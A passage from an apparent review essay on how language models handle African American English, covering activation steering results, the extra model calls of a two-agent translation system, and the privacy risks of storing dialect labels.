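To find the direction for AAE, they subtracted the hidden state for the SAE text from the one for the AAE text in 7,000 pairs. They averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction v for each layer. They then looked for the layers that mattered most. In 1,200 sentences they scrambled the AAE words with random noise, restored one layer at a time and measured how far the model's preference for AAE endings recovered. Steering changes the four most important layers:

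new hidden state = h + βwv

Here w is the layer's share of the total effect, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model using 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 others. The table shows the percentage of AAE openings for which the models chose the AAE ending.

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt with examples | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
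| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering had the largest effect in every model, but the models still chose the SAE ending at least a third of the time. After an SAE opening, the share of SAE endings they chose changed by at most three points. Steering also raised agreement between AAE and SAE sentiment labels by 0.04 to 0.14. Accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic questions changed by at most 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The clearest side effect was in Phi-3, which became 19% worse at predicting SAE text by a standard measure.

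The three speakers also compared endings for 200 tweets without knowing which came from a steered model. They found the steered ending a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of judgements and the ordinary one in 9.8%. They flagged exaggerated AAE in 5.1% of the steered endings and 35.2% of the ordinary ones, so steering didn't work by overusing dialect features.

The study is good evidence that steering makes a model more willing to continue in AAE. It is weaker evidence that steering would improve a privacy assistant, because the researchers didn't test whether steered models answer AAE questions more accurately. Steering also requires access to a model's internal calculations, so a company couldn't steer a model it rents through an ordinary online service.

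### Computation and the user's voice

The two-agent system calls the model at least three times, compared with once for a single prompt, and each revision adds as many as two more calls. To label 100 policy sentences for one question, it could translate once and then label and check each sentence, for a total of 201 calls. If the Dialect Agent objected to 23 labels and one revision settled each case, the total would be 247. The calls for each sentence must also run in order, so the user waits longer.

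A designer could make fewer extra calls by finding the relevant passage first and checking only the final answer. Steering and LoRA need no extra calls, but they require control of the model.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* raises a different objection, that translating AAE into SAE erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias in place. Translation does leave the model's bias in place, but whether it harms the user depends on what she sees. A writing tool that replaces her words takes away her way of speaking, but a privacy assistant can leave her question as she typed it and use the translation only to search the policy.

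Translation can still lose meaning. For example, a question with the habitual "be" might become "Is the app tracking me?", which asks only about the present moment. The Dialect Agent might detect this because it checks the answer against the original question. But the same model made the translation, so it may misinterpret the question the same way twice. In ReDial, too, rephrasing AAE prompts in SAE helped but did not close the gap.

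### Dialect as personal data

Klisura and colleagues gave their system the right dialect description for every question. A real assistant would have to ask the user which variety she speaks or infer it from her writing. Either way, a company would gain new information about a user who came to find out what it knows about her.

That information is sensitive because a dialect can suggest a person's race, region or class. When Ullasci and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to name the writers of AAE sentences, it suggested names such as Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone, which it didn't suggest for the SAE versions. It also inferred that the writers had limited schooling and a working-class background. The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and a stored "African American English" label could plausibly count as such data. If misused, these labels could help advertisers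 exclude people or help the police monitor them.

Dialect labels make it easy to sort millions of users at once, even though each question already reveals the dialect to anyone who reads it. Held and colleagues released TADA under a licence that forbids using it to target dialect speakers for surveillance or discrimination. The licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but others could ignore it.

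A system may not need to label the user's dialect. The two-agent system kept nearly all of its average score when the prompt didn't name the dialect, though its scores varied more. DADA responds to grammatical features without naming the dialect. A company might be able to apply steering to every user, since it barely changed the models' choices after SAE openings. These methods still process signs of dialect briefly, but the company has no reason to store them.

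Where a dialect label does improve the answers, the user could choose it in a setting stored on her phone. The phone would send the label to the server only with her question, which the company would then delete. Letting her choose would also avoid wrong guesses by software, which are likely. Liu and colleagues note that even the best dialect identification programs have trouble telling major varieties of English apart. Nobody has measured how a description of the wrong dialect affects the two-agent system's answers.
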